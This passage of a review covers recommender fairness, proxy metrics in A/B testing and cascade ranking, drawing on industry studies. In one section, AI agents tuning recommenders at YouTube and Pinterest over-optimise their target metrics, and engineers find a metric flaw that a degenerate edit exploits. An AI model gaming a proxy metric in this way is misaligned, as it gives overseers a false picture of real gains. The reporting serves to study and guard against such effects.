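In the simulation in the table, accuracy for group A rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but accuracy for group B fell from 0.74 to 0.65. A third version of matching raised group A's accuracy to 0.76 without lowering group B's, but it used the record of which items people had clicked, which a live system doesn't have when it ranks them. For the retrained models, Wang and colleagues report only the gaps, so it is unclear whether the fairness gain also lowered accuracy for one group. They don't report an A/B test.

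The three models' scores were mostly correlated. Wang and colleagues think this made it easier for fairness to carry over to the whole system. A platform whose models often disagree might get a result more like the last column of the first table.

### Searching for fairer serving weights

Hsu and colleagues started with models that were about equally accurate for two groups of users, with AUCs that differed by at most 0.02 between the groups, and changed only the serving weights. They used four datasets: film ratings from MovieLens, clothing purchases from ModCloth, electronics purchases and one synthetic dataset. In each, one group made up 80% of users. They then simulated a difference in what the groups wanted by giving each group its own true weights for two outcomes.

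Their method is a form of Bayesian optimisation that looks for high average utility and equality at the same time. It works as follows:

1. Pick a set of serving weights and use them on a batch of simulated users. The system fetches 20 items for each user and shows the one with the highest score.
2. Calculate the users' average utility and how equal the two groups' utilities are.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to each of these results. This is a statistical model that estimates the result for weights that nobody has tried yet, along with how uncertain the estimate is.
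4. Use the estimates to propose ten new sets of weights that might offer a better trade-off, and try the one with the highest expected equality.
5. Repeat. Each trial had 20 rounds, and Hsu and colleagues ran 20 trials per dataset.

For equality, they use an index called Deviation from Equal Representation. Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, introduced it at LinkedIn to flag A/B tests that affect some groups more than others. For k groups with average outcomes μ₁ to μ_k, each group's share sᵢ is its average divided by the sum of all the averages, and the index is

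D = k/(k − 1) × [(s₁ − 1/k)² + … + (s_k − 1/k)²]

With two groups, this is the gap between their averages, divided by the sum of the averages, then squared. It is 0 if the groups do equally well and 1 if one group gets everything. Hsu and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that a higher value means more equality. Their printed formula therefore gives 1 for equal groups, although their text gives the value as 0.

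In the two-job case, showing job A to everyone gives the majority a utility of 0.76 and the minority 0.34. The gap is 0.42 and the sum is 1.10, so the index in its reversed form is 1 − (0.42/1.10)², or about 0.85. Showing job B to everyone gives utilities of 0.38 and 0.62, and the index rises to about 0.94. But average utility falls from 0.676 to 0.428, because the majority loses more per person than the minority gains and is four times as large.

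The index doesn't measure that loss, since it depends only on the ratio between the groups' averages. Halving everyone's utility would leave it unchanged. Friedberg and colleagues say that equal representation is not the same as fairness, partly because groups may want different things. They use the index to decide which experiments need a closer look. A search that tries to maximise the index needs a second measure, such as average utility, to keep the search from making everyone equally badly off.

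Hsu and colleagues combine the two measures into the area that the results cover on a graph of utility against equality. Job A covers a rectangle of 0.676 × 0.85, or about 0.58. Job B adds a strip of about 0.04 because it is more equal than A, although its utility is lower. A platform searching for the largest area would therefore try both jobs and then choose between them. If it searched for utility alone and expected B's utility to be 0.428, it would have no reason to try B.

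On all four datasets, the combined search found results that were significantly more equal than those from random search or a search for utility alone. It also found most of the best available trade-offs. Its weakest result was on the electronics data, where its average utility was slightly below that of random search. Almost any weights gave similar results there, so searching could improve little, and the search for utility alone also did worse than random search on average.

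These results show that the search can work if groups really do want different things and the platform can measure what they get. They don't show how much real groups differ, because Hsu and colleagues invented the preferences. The outcomes in the two shopping datasets also tended to rise and fall together. Hsu and colleagues considered this unrealistic for a system with several models, so they inverted one of the outcomes. In the electronics data they inverted the rating, so a simulated user could gain utility from a product because real customers had rated it poorly.

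In the simulation, each user's utility is also known, whereas a live platform would have to estimate it from outcomes such as hires. At the higher French hire rate, a test would need 3.8 million recommendations per version to detect a 10% improvement. To detect the same improvement within a group that receives a fifth of the recommendations, it would need about 19 million. Bayesian optimisation uses results from similar sets of weights, so it needs less data for each set, but a platform would probably still have to use a faster proxy for each group's utility. The experiments changed only the weights, so they don't test Hsu and colleagues' claim about unequal retrieval.

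### Why the two fairness results are compatible

Wang and colleagues found that fixing models separately nearly made a system fair, while Hsu and colleagues argue that fair models are not enough. Both can be right, because Wang and colleagues measured item-side fairness and Hsu and colleagues measured user-side fairness. A job site could rank small and large employers' vacancies equally accurately and still show job A to people who would rather have job B. It could also serve men and women equally well while ranking every small employer's vacancies near the bottom.

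The studies also assume different causes of the unfairness. In the production recommender, the models' scores differed between the groups, so correcting the models addressed the cause. Hsu and colleagues started with equally accurate models, which removed that cause, and then added a difference in preferences that no correction to a click model could remove.

Differences in their data probably widened the gap between the two studies' results. Wang and colleagues' models made predictions that mostly agreed, while Hsu and colleagues deliberately made their outcomes conflict. If the jobs people click on are usually also the jobs they apply for, the system will pick the same job under most serving weights, so the choice of weights matters little. A platform can correlate its own models' predictions to check which situation it is in before deciding whether to work on the models or the weights.

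### Correcting one stage against the final output

Two recent studies of AI question-answering systems suggest that correcting a single stage can be enough if engineers judge the correction by the whole system's output. These systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retrieval stage finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. They share the first stages of a recommender but produce text rather than recommendations, so the findings may not transfer directly.

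In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems for examples of people, such as a famous athlete, where the answer could be a man or a woman. They scored bias from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women). A system built on the large language model Llama 405B scored −0.64 with an ordinary retrieval model. They then trained retrieval models with many levels of bias and found that the system's bias rose roughly in line with that of its retrieval model.

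The system became neutral only when the retrieval model had a bias of 0.32 towards women, which offset the language model's bias towards men. That retrieval model would have failed a fairness check on its own, but making it neutral would have skewed the system's answers towards men.

The right amount of bias also depended on the language model. On political questions, it ranged from −0.22 to 0.53 across the tested systems, where positive numbers mean a conservative lean. Replacing the language model might therefore require retraining the retrieval stage. Dwork and colleagues raised much the same objection to tests of a whole pipeline.

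In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) adjusted only the ranker, which picks five documents from the 30 retrieved. Each question had two correct answers, a man and a woman, and they counted how often the system named only one. The system favoured men on some topics and women on others, so the overall average gender skew was close to zero even though most topics were skewed.

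They trained a separate version of the ranker for each topic, using the system's answers to work out which documents pushed it towards the man or the woman. The average gap across nine topics fell by 51%, from 1.7 to 0.8 percentage points, and accuracy stayed at about 55%. On a second dataset, which they hadn't used for training, the gap fell by 40%. A single ranker for all topics didn't help, because it corrected most topics in the same direction.

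Balancing the documents by gender, without looking at the answers, was less reliable. It widened the gap on the first dataset, from 1.7 to 1.9 points, and narrowed it on the second, from 1.6 to 1.1. On the first dataset, the retrieval stage was better at finding the woman's article on eight of the nine topics, yet the final answers favoured the man on four. On some topics, an audit of the retrieval stage alone would therefore have found a bias in the opposite direction to the one in the final answers.

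Park and colleagues conclude that correcting one component can be enough. This is a more hopeful reading of the theory Wang and colleagues started from. But the gaps were small to begin with, and the language model stayed fixed throughout each test. In a recommender, the final output would be people's outcomes, which are much slower and more expensive to collect than a model's answers.

### Producers who adapt to the ranker

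All these tests hold the items fixed. On a real platform, employers and other producers can change their listings to rank higher, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a language model as the ranker and documents on six subjects, from retail products to news.

In each of 20 rounds, the ranker ordered the documents for each query. A simple statistical model then found the five features, such as length or the number of paragraphs, that best distinguished the top 10% from the rest. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the other documents to be more like the top 10%, without changing the facts. A third language model scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

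Gao and colleagues measured the correlation between a document's quality and how closely it matched the winning features. The correlation fell on all six subjects, by between 0.018 for books and 0.107 for general web questions, so the winning features became a poorer guide to quality. Quality changed little on most subjects. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rose from 3.51 to 3.62 for retail and fell from 3.02 to 2.84 for books.

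To check that rewriting alone wasn't responsible, they repeated the simulation on three subjects with randomly chosen target features. The correlation barely changed for retail and debate and fell by 0.036 for news, compared with falls of 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104 when the documents copied the winners. This supports their explanation, but the comparison is rough because the correlation for debate started at 0.104 in the main runs and only 0.009 in the control runs. That difference is larger than two of the three declines they are trying to explain.

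The decline was also uneven. The correlation for news was 0.164 at the start, 0.191 in round 15 and 0.060 in round 20. On every subject, the correlation started at about 0.2 or less, so the winning features were never a good guide to quality. Some of the decline may also be a statistical effect. As more documents acquire the winning features, how well they match those features may vary less, and a correlation tends to weaken when one of its variables varies less.

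Gao and colleagues checked the quality scores against three human raters on 60 documents and found moderate agreement, with a correlation of 0.58. The simulated producers respond to clear signals about what ranks well, don't plan ahead, and face a ranker that doesn't adapt to them. Real producers have less information but are more strategic, and real platforms retrain their rankers, so the effect could be smaller or larger outside the simulation.

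## Live experiments on whether proxy gains predict long-term gains

Companies can't tell from stored click data whether a change that brings more clicks also keeps people on the platform six months later. To find out, they have compared each change's effect on the proxy with its effect on the north star metric across hundreds of past A/B tests. In these tests, well-chosen proxies rarely move clearly in the opposite direction from the north star metric. But they predict small effects much less reliably, and a proxy can stop being predictive when a team designs a change specifically to move it.

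### Why a correlation between users is not enough

On most platforms, people who click more are also more likely to stay, but both may reflect how much they already liked the platform. Getting people to click more therefore may not make them stay.

Suppose 40% of a site's users click on a recommendation in their first week. Six months later, 80% of those users are still active, compared with 50% of the users who didn't click, so overall retention is 62%. The site then tests a new version in which 50% of users click. The table compares a forecast based on the old version with two possible outcomes.

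| Version | Users who click | Clickers who stay | Non-clickers who stay | All users who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| New version, as forecast | 50% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| New version with a bigger button | 50% | 74% | 50% | 62% |
| New version with misleading titles | 50% | 70% | 50% | 60% |

Clickers are more likely to stay than non-clickers in every row, so clicking and staying are always positively correlated. With the bigger button, ten more people in every hundred click, but they are no more likely to stay than before. With the misleading titles, the extra clicks disappoint people and drive two in every hundred away, so the goal falls even though the proxy rises.

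The forecast of 65% depends on the surrogate assumption that people with the same proxy value have the same long-term prospects, whichever version they saw. If S is the proxy, Y the long-term outcome and T the version, then P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S). The assumption fails in the last two rows because the share of clickers who stay is no longer 80%. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of using counts of a type of white blood cell in place of deaths from AIDS.

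In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, reports seeing teams there raise a proxy by 20% and later find that the north star metric had barely moved. The post's main example of a proxy is the number of songs people like. People usually like songs they mean to play again, but likes become weaker evidence of that once the team enlarges or animates the button, just as job applications become weaker evidence of interest when the form takes one click. Schultzberg gives no other figures, so the post shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

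Optimising a proxy directly could still work if nearly all of a change's effect on retention passed through the proxy and the relationship held at every level. Schultzberg thinks teams can rarely verify this. Spotify's usual safeguard is to release a successful change to 90% of users and keep the other 10% on the old version for several weeks.

A good average can also hide harm to some users. If a change raises retention by one percentage point for 80% of users and lowers it by two points for the rest, average retention still rises by 0.4 points. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for scoring proxies, searches for groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect.

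### Treating each past test as one observation

A platform can avoid relying on the surrogate assumption by checking whether the past tests that raised the proxy most also raised the north star most. This gives one data point per test instead of one per user, so the platform needs many tests. It also has to assume that future changes will resemble past ones. If every past test improved the recommendations themselves, the results would not show that a change like bigger buttons could raise the proxy without raising the north star.

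Noise can distort the correlation between the two metrics in such an archive. Random assignment sometimes puts a few more enthusiasts in one group than in the other, and enthusiasts both click more and stay longer. The two metrics would therefore tend to move together even in A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2. The errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53.

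One way to remove the shared error is to split each test's users into two random halves, then measure the proxy in one half and the north star in the other. In *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, did this for 262 tests on a single consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group. The north star was profit during the test and the following four weeks. Only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on profit reflected real differences between the tested changes, and the uncertainty range for that figure included zero.

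A correlation across customers can't establish that a proxy works, but on this platform it helped identify the better candidates, more than the earlier example might suggest. Provenzano ranked 69 candidate proxies by how closely their errors tracked the north star's errors, which mostly reflects how the two metrics correlate across customers. This ranking had a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking from the split halves.

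Subtracting the shared error can make the choice between proxies less reliable. Suppose candidate A's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the north star's, and candidate B's have 0.8. If shared error adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, the raw figures are 2.0 and 1.2. A perfect correction recovers 1.0 and 0.8, but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2. The noise from having a limited number of tests stays the same, so the platform would need about 16 times as many tests to rank the two candidates as reliably as before.

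In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method ordered pairs of candidates correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulation itself, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%, so much of its success came from that error. On a platform with a lot of clickbait, the error could favor the worse candidate, because people who click more would also buy more, even though changes that raised clicks would lower sales.

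### Sensitivity against agreement

Even a platform that could measure this relationship perfectly would have to trade a proxy's sensitivity against its agreement with the long-term outcome. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, 2025) studied more than 300 tests on a large recommender, with daily active users as the north star. Each test ran for 30 days, and they used the average over the last seven days as the long-term result. They compared 70 metrics on sensitivity, the share of tests in which a metric moved significantly, and on agreement, its correlation with the long-term north star. More sensitive metrics generally had lower agreement. The early value of daily active users had the highest agreement and the lowest sensitivity.

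Zito and colleagues' method searches for weighted combinations of metrics where improving either quality would lower the other. The team then picks one using its own judgement. In more than 500 later tests, the chosen combination was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early north star. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy also moved significantly 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early north star.

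In that set of tests, the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the north star. In other analyses, it did so in fewer than 1% of experiments. This is good evidence that a carefully built proxy can be safe, but Zito and colleagues don't disclose how often the north star moved significantly, so the number of chances for a clear contradiction is unknown. A 30-day test also can't detect harm that takes a year to appear. The researchers refit the proxy every five or six months, and recommend permanently keeping some users on a version without the changes approved using the proxy.

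Tripuraneni and colleagues combine sensitivity and agreement into one number, the correlation between the proxy's measured effect and the north star's true effect:

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. The signal is the variance of the proxy's true effect across tests, and the noise is the variance of the error in measuring it. The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose an early retention metric has an r of 0.9 and noise equal to 8 times its signal, while a click metric has an r of 0.6 and noise equal to 0.44 times its signal. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.50, so the click metric is the better guide. With ten times as many users, the noise falls to a tenth and the qualities become 0.67 and 0.59, so the retention metric is better.

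Their method sets the weights of a composite proxy separately for each test, based on the test's size. They evaluated it on 307 past tests of an industrial recommender, scoring it only on tests they hadn't used to fit it. The proxy score in the table is the number of tests in which the proxy and the north star both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, with the result rescaled.

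| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with weights that depend on test size | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Composite with fixed weights | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Single metric 1 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Single metric 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Single metric 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Both composites beat the single metrics overall, but adapting the weights to test size helped only a little. A quality of 0.30 is fairly low. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, the measured proxy effect and the true north star effect have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π, or about 60%. Under the same assumptions, a significant rise in the proxy would mean a true rise in the north star about 70% of the time.

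These figures are compatible with Zito and colleagues' contradiction rate of less than 1%, because that rate counts only tests in which both metrics moved clearly. Most changes to a mature recommender have tiny effects, and for these the proxy often moves in the wrong direction. A company that launches hundreds of small changes should therefore expect many of them to be slightly harmful.

### Counting wrong-direction errors

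In *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) tried to learn the best combination of metrics automatically at the Indian video platforms ShareChat and Moj. They used 153 past tests, 58 of which had a clear winner, and more than 25,000 A/A comparisons. They counted three kinds of error: a metric that moves when nothing has changed, a metric that doesn't move when something has changed, and a metric that moves significantly in the wrong direction.

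Learning a sensitive metric by maximising its average z-score (the measured effect divided by its standard error) can let a large success in one test outweigh a serious mistake in another. In an example from the paper, one metric has z-scores of 1.90 and 3.50 in two tests that both had a real winner, while another has −2.58 and 8.00. The second has a slightly higher average (2.71 versus 2.70), even though it strongly favours the loser in the first test. Metrics learned this way made wrong-direction errors on both platforms.

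Jeunen and Ustimenko instead minimised p-values, which barely fall when an already clear result becomes clearer. They kept only learned metrics that had shown no wrong-direction errors. Using these alongside the north star and the best existing proxies, they could reach the north star's usual level of confidence with as little as 12% of the users. Much of this gain came from combining metrics. On its own, a learned metric missed about as many real effects as the best existing proxy.

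Ratios, such as click-through rate, also often moved in the wrong direction. If a change increases likes by 5% and video plays by 10%, likes per play fall by about 4.5%, even though people do more of both. Raw totals can also be misleading, because a few very active users produce most of the events. It worked better to count the days on which each user watched at least a certain number of videos.

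A companion paper, *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024), reports three proxies that never significantly contradicted ShareChat's north star in any past test: daily active users, a count of the days on which users engaged positively with something, and time spent. Using all three reduced missed effects by 35% compared with daily active users alone. But Jeunen and colleagues chose these proxies partly for their clean record, and a clean record in a small archive of tests is limited evidence. A proxy with no errors in 58 conclusive tests could still have a true error rate as high as about 5%.

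### When to trust the proxy and when the north star

In many tests, the platform can measure the north star but gets a very noisy answer. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how much weight to give each metric. The blended result is

a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the north star)

and the platform launches the change if this is significantly above zero. Chou chooses a to maximise the expected gain in the north star. For reasonably large tests, a very good approximation is

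(a, 1 − a) ∝ (Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects across past tests, and Γ is its north star column, which contains the covariance of each metric's true effects with the north star's. Ω is the covariance of the two metrics across users, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the significance threshold. As n grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero and all the weight moves to the north star.

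In Chou's simulations, the true effects on the proxy and the north star have a correlation of 0.8. With these settings, the formula puts about 93% of the weight on the proxy when each group has 1,000 users, 21% when each has 10,000 and 2% when each has 100,000.

If a platform looked only at the proxy, larger tests would make it more likely to launch changes that have no effect on the north star, because larger tests are more likely to detect any movement those changes cause in the proxy. In the same settings, a proxy-only rule would launch a change with no north star effect about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group, and about 45% of the time with 20,000. A rule that used only the north star would do so 5% of the time at any test size.

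Chou applied the method to a programme of 15 tests at Netflix, which covered 50 new versions. The north star was what Chou calls plays, and the proxy was the clicks that come before them. Clicks moved significantly in about 60% of the versions and plays in about 25%. For a typical test, with 5 million users per group, the formula put 52% of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million users, it put all of the weight on clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% on plays. The weights depend on the units of each metric, so a 52% weight doesn't mean that clicks determine half of the decision.

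The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size, and using only clicks beat using only plays at every size up to 25 million users per group. The result for clicks is the strongest argument for proxies in these studies, because it implies that a platform that refused to use proxies would lose more from missing good changes than it would gain from avoiding bad ones. But Chou calculated these returns from a model fitted to past tests and doesn't report how launches chosen by the blend turned out. Plays are also still a proxy for whether people keep their subscriptions, only one step closer than clicks.

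### Two reversals from search engines

Some of the clearest cases of a metric improving while the product gets worse come from web search. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug showed people very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% because people hadn't found what they wanted and searched again. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the ordinary results were so bad that people clicked on ads instead. Microsoft judged Bing's progress by its share of searches and its revenue, so the bug looked like an improvement by those measures.

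The bug was an accident, and anyone looking at the results page could have seen that something was wrong. Google's advertising research concerns a more ordinary decision, how many ads to show. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes measuring "ads blindness", a lasting fall in people's willingness to interact with ads. To separate this from the immediate effect of a change, an experimenter can later show the treatment and control groups the same ads and compare how often they click.

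Suppose a site shows 20% more ads and the click rate per ad immediately drops by 5%, because the extra ads are worse. Revenue rises by 14%, and a two-week test looks like a success. If people then gradually learn to ignore the ads and the click rate falls by another 15%, revenue ends up about 3% below where it started.

Showing fewer ads earned Google less in the short term but more in the long term, according to Linden's (2022) summary of the research, *Focus on the Long-term*. The research paper, also titled *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes ads blindness to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on before. Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages as a result of the research. The researchers also built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term metrics. This gave them a better proxy, which they could trust because they had already measured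 the long-term effect.

### Predicting the live result from stored data

Engineers usually use offline metrics to decide which models to test live. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, checked which of these metrics predicted sales at the German online retailer OTTO. They trained one model with an adjustable setting that shifts its recommendations between items people are likely to click on and items they are likely to order. They then gave each of five random groups of users a different setting for two weeks in 2024, which produced about 26.5 million impressions.

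The two offline metrics were recall at 20 for clicked items and order density, the share of clicked items in the model's top 20 that people then ordered. Recall predicted the click-through rate, order density predicted how often a click led to an order, and recall multiplied by order density predicted units sold.

A 1% increase in recall went with a 0.9% rise in the click-through rate but a 0.2% fall in orders per click. Together these imply about 0.7% more orders per impression, so moving towards clicks was still the better choice on this site, although orders per click alone would have suggested the opposite.

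The experiment covered 26.5 million impressions, but its evidence is limited because each offline metric took only five values and a single setting controlled all the metrics. Any other quantity that rose steadily with that setting would also have appeared to predict the results. The experiment shows that recall is a useful guide when OTTO adjusts this model, but a new model could raise recall in a different way, for example by recommending only bestsellers.

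### AI agents that tune recommenders

In 2026, companies began to describe recommenders that AI agents redesign with little human help. These agents are language models that can write code, run experiments and act on the results. Because they can try far more changes than engineers can, they optimise their target metric much harder.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that evaluates proxies and north star metrics in separate loops. In the fast loop, one agent proposes changes to the ranking model, trains the new versions and scores them on stored data. In the slow loop, a second agent picks the most promising versions for live tests and records their effects on the north star metrics. Both agents read a shared journal of past results, so the first agent can avoid changes that looked good offline but failed with real users.

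Some of the proposals change the reward, the formula that defines what the model should predict. The agent can't compare these versions by training loss, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task, and so a lower loss, than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction. It instead checks how well each model's predictions match signs of lasting interest, such as long watches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does better offline may still leave users less satisfied, so the slow loop makes the final selection.

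On one main YouTube surface, six of the seven reported changes significantly improved the metric for that surface, by between 0.09% and 0.21%. Only four significantly improved the metric for YouTube as a whole, by 0.05% or 0.06%. On another surface, a new model design raised the local metric by 1.10% and the YouTube-wide one by 0.08%. Some of this difference is dilution, since each surface is only part of YouTube. But the local metric alone would not have shown that one change, which raised it by 0.12%, had a slightly negative, though not statistically significant, estimated effect on YouTube as a whole.

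The agents run on the order of a hundred experiments a week, while engineers run one to ten. If a hundred changes all had no effect, about two or three would still look like significant improvements at the usual 5% threshold. Wang and colleagues report the successful launches but not how many changes did well offline and then failed in live tests. That number would be the most direct evidence of how good the fast loop's proxies are.

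Pinterest engineers tested more explicitly whether an agent was exploiting its metric. In Hou, Yang and colleagues' *Weight Coding* (2026), an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 edited the weights of a trained retrieval model for image search. It evaluated more than 2,000 kinds of edit and about 190,000 further candidates. With so many attempts, some edits were bound to look good by luck. Of the large-effect edits that the agent measured again on another day, 23% had the opposite effect.

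The engineers therefore kept some days of data out of the search. On average, the searched edits' gain in recall at 10 was 4.5 percentage points smaller on these held-out days than on the day used for the search. The gain was still positive on every held-out day, and the best edit gained 15 points under the company's standard evaluation. This is what we would expect from selection error, which inflated the improvement measured on the search day but did not account for all of it.

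The engineers also found a flaw in the metric. The evaluation ranked the right item by counting how many others had strictly higher scores, so tied items did not count against it. A diagnostic edit that made the items' embeddings collapse together raised recall at 10 from 0.626 to 0.639, even though it made the model worse at telling items apart. The engineers then also scored each edit with tied items ranked ahead of the right one.

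The engineers first had the agent improve recall, an offline metric, across all kinds of engagement, which in Pinterest's data mostly meant closeups, or taps to view an image in detail. Six edited models were then tested live, with about 10 million users per version. The gain in recall predicted the gain in closeups per impression very well, with a correlation of 0.97 across the six models, and closeups per user rose in all six. But saves, which are usually a sign of more lasting interest, fell in five of them, by up to 3.9%.

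When the engineers changed the target to saves, three new models raised saves by 8.4% to 10.7% and closeups by 4.8% to 7.6%. Long clicks, in which people leave for another site and stay there a while, fell by 15% to 25%. The agent had become very good at improving whichever metric the engineers targeted, which made the choice of metric more important. All these figures cover only the images that the edited retrieval model supplied. Hou and colleagues note that the ranker showed more of those images and fewer from other retrieval models, so part of the gain was offset by losses elsewhere in the system.

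## Live experiments that change one stage or replace the pipeline

If badly matched stages substantially hurt a platform's performance, coordinating them should improve its live results. Some companies have tested this by retraining the early stages without changing the ranker, and others by replacing the whole cascade with one model. Retraining the early stages has brought modest gains that are fairly easy to interpret. Replacing the cascade has sometimes brought much larger gains, but they can't all be attributed to better coordination because the replacement changes many other things at once.

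### An early stage only has to keep the good items

Suppose a retrieval model receives 40 items, ten of them good, and passes 30 to the ranker. It only needs to keep the good items out of its bottom ten, because the ranker will put the remaining 30 in order. A training loss that penalises every wrongly ordered pair is therefore stricter than necessary. Of the 780 pairs among 40 items, 480 contain two good items or two bad ones, and their order makes no difference to how many good items reach the ranker. A small, fast model that uses its capacity on those pairs may have less left for the rest.

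Earlier attempts to coordinate stages often set this stricter target. Work on the stage just before the ranker, such as Gu and Sheng's, aimed for consistency, meaning that the two stages order items the same way. *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods. ICC (2019) combines the stages' scores and trains the stages jointly. RankFlow (2022) trains each stage on the items that the previous stage passes to it, and teaches each stage to imitate the next. Full-stage learning to rank (2024) trains every stage on items from all stages, ordered by how far each item got.

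Wang and colleagues compared these methods on RecFlow, the dataset that records items discarded at each stage. Ten of the 40 candidate items counted as correct. Retrieval kept 30 of the 40, and the ranker kept 20 of those. The table shows the share of correct items that each model kept when it chose from all 40, and the share that remained after both stages.

| What training asks of the models | Retrieval alone | Ranker alone | Both stages |
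|---|---|---|---|
| Put every pair in order | 93.2% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| Tell right items from wrong ones | 97.1% | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Put pairs in order, mainly near the top | 96.9% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Keep the right items, each model separately | 97.0% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Keep the right items, with a joint loss added | 97.0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

Training models to put every pair in order gave the worst result, although the third row's models trained on the same items. The retrieval model with the highest recall belonged to the second-worst system, so an engineer choosing by recall would have picked the wrong row. The joint loss helped, but two thirds of the improvement over the third row came from the looser target alone. Training stages together also doesn't guarantee a better result. ICC did so and kept only 81.3% of the right items, fewer than the separately trained models in the second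 row.

A test with three stages shows more clearly that early stages don't need to order items well. The full method ordered items worse at every stage than the method in the third row. At retrieval, its NDCG, a measure of ordering that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the other method. Yet it kept 73.9% of the right items through all three stages, while the other method kept 73.2%. Retrieval is easier in this test than in real systems, which discard nearly all items at that stage. Here, a model that picked 30 of the 40 items at random would keep 75% of the right ones.

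### A loss for the whole cascade

The joint loss is based on the probability that an item survives both stages. Wang and colleagues approximate this as p₁p₂, where p₁ is the probability that retrieval keeps the item and p₂ is the probability that the ranker keeps it. The product slightly underestimates the true probability, because retrieval also removes some of the item's competitors. The loss is −ln(p₁p₂) for a right item and −ln(1 − p₁p₂) for a wrong one.

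For a right item, the logarithm splits into separate terms, so training pushes each model to keep the item regardless of what the other does. The coordination comes from wrong items, which training pushes retrieval to drop with a strength of p₂/(1 − p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that retrieval and the ranker keep the item. If p₁ is 0.8 and the ranker would probably let the item through (p₂ = 0.9), the strength is about 3.2. If the ranker would almost certainly reject it (p₂ = 0.05), the strength is about 0.05. Retrieval therefore learns mainly to remove the wrong items that the ranker would let through.

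Wang and colleagues tested the method for 15 days in the advertising system of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, retraining only the first two of the system's four stages. Each version received 10% of the traffic. Compared with full-stage learning to rank, training each stage separately on a looser target raised revenue by 1.66% and conversions, the actions that advertisers want from users, by 0.65%. The joint method raised them by 4.1% and 1.6%. The difference between these two versions is good live evidence that training stages together can help.

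The test is weaker evidence that users were better off. Revenue rose faster than conversions, so revenue per conversion went up by about 2.5%. The "right" items were also the ads that the existing ranking stage selected. The early stages learned to supply those ads, so if the ranker had ranked misleading ads highly, they would have learned to find more of them.

### Separate goals within retrieval

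Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, changed only the retrieval stage of Kwai, Kuaishou's short-video app in Brazil. In their system, each video has a short code, called a semantic ID, whose parts run from coarse to fine, so similar videos tend to have similar codes. The generative retrieval model reads a person's history and generates codes one part at a time, much as a language model generates words.

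The old version had one decoder, the part of the model that generates the codes. The new version kept it and added three specialised decoders, for watch time, shares and new content. Each specialist is a small set of adjustments to the general decoder, and training one for its goal can't alter the others. Every decoder gets a fixed quota of candidates and has to skip videos that another decoder has already proposed. In offline tests with a similar set of decoders, the model proposed 512 different videos when the decoders had to skip duplicates and about 208 when they didn't, because they kept choosing the same ones.

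In offline tests, each specialist decoder beat the general decoder on its own goal but did worse on some of the others. For example, the watch-time decoder found 20.4% of later viewing, weighted by watch time, compared with 19.2% for the general decoder. But it found only 11.4% of the videos people liked, compared with 13.2%. Together, the decoders beat the general one on all four measures and found more liked videos than the specialist for likes alone.

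The live test ran for seven days, with 7.32% of devices on the new version and 14.64% on the old one. Both versions used the same ranking stages. The generative model supplied 57% of the videos people saw. Usage time per device rose by 0.37%, the number of users retained after seven days by 0.19%, and the measure of new content by 2.09%. All 11 reported outcomes, including likes, comments and follows, improved significantly. Gains of this size matter at Kuaishou, where engineers treat a 0.1% change in app time as statistically significant.

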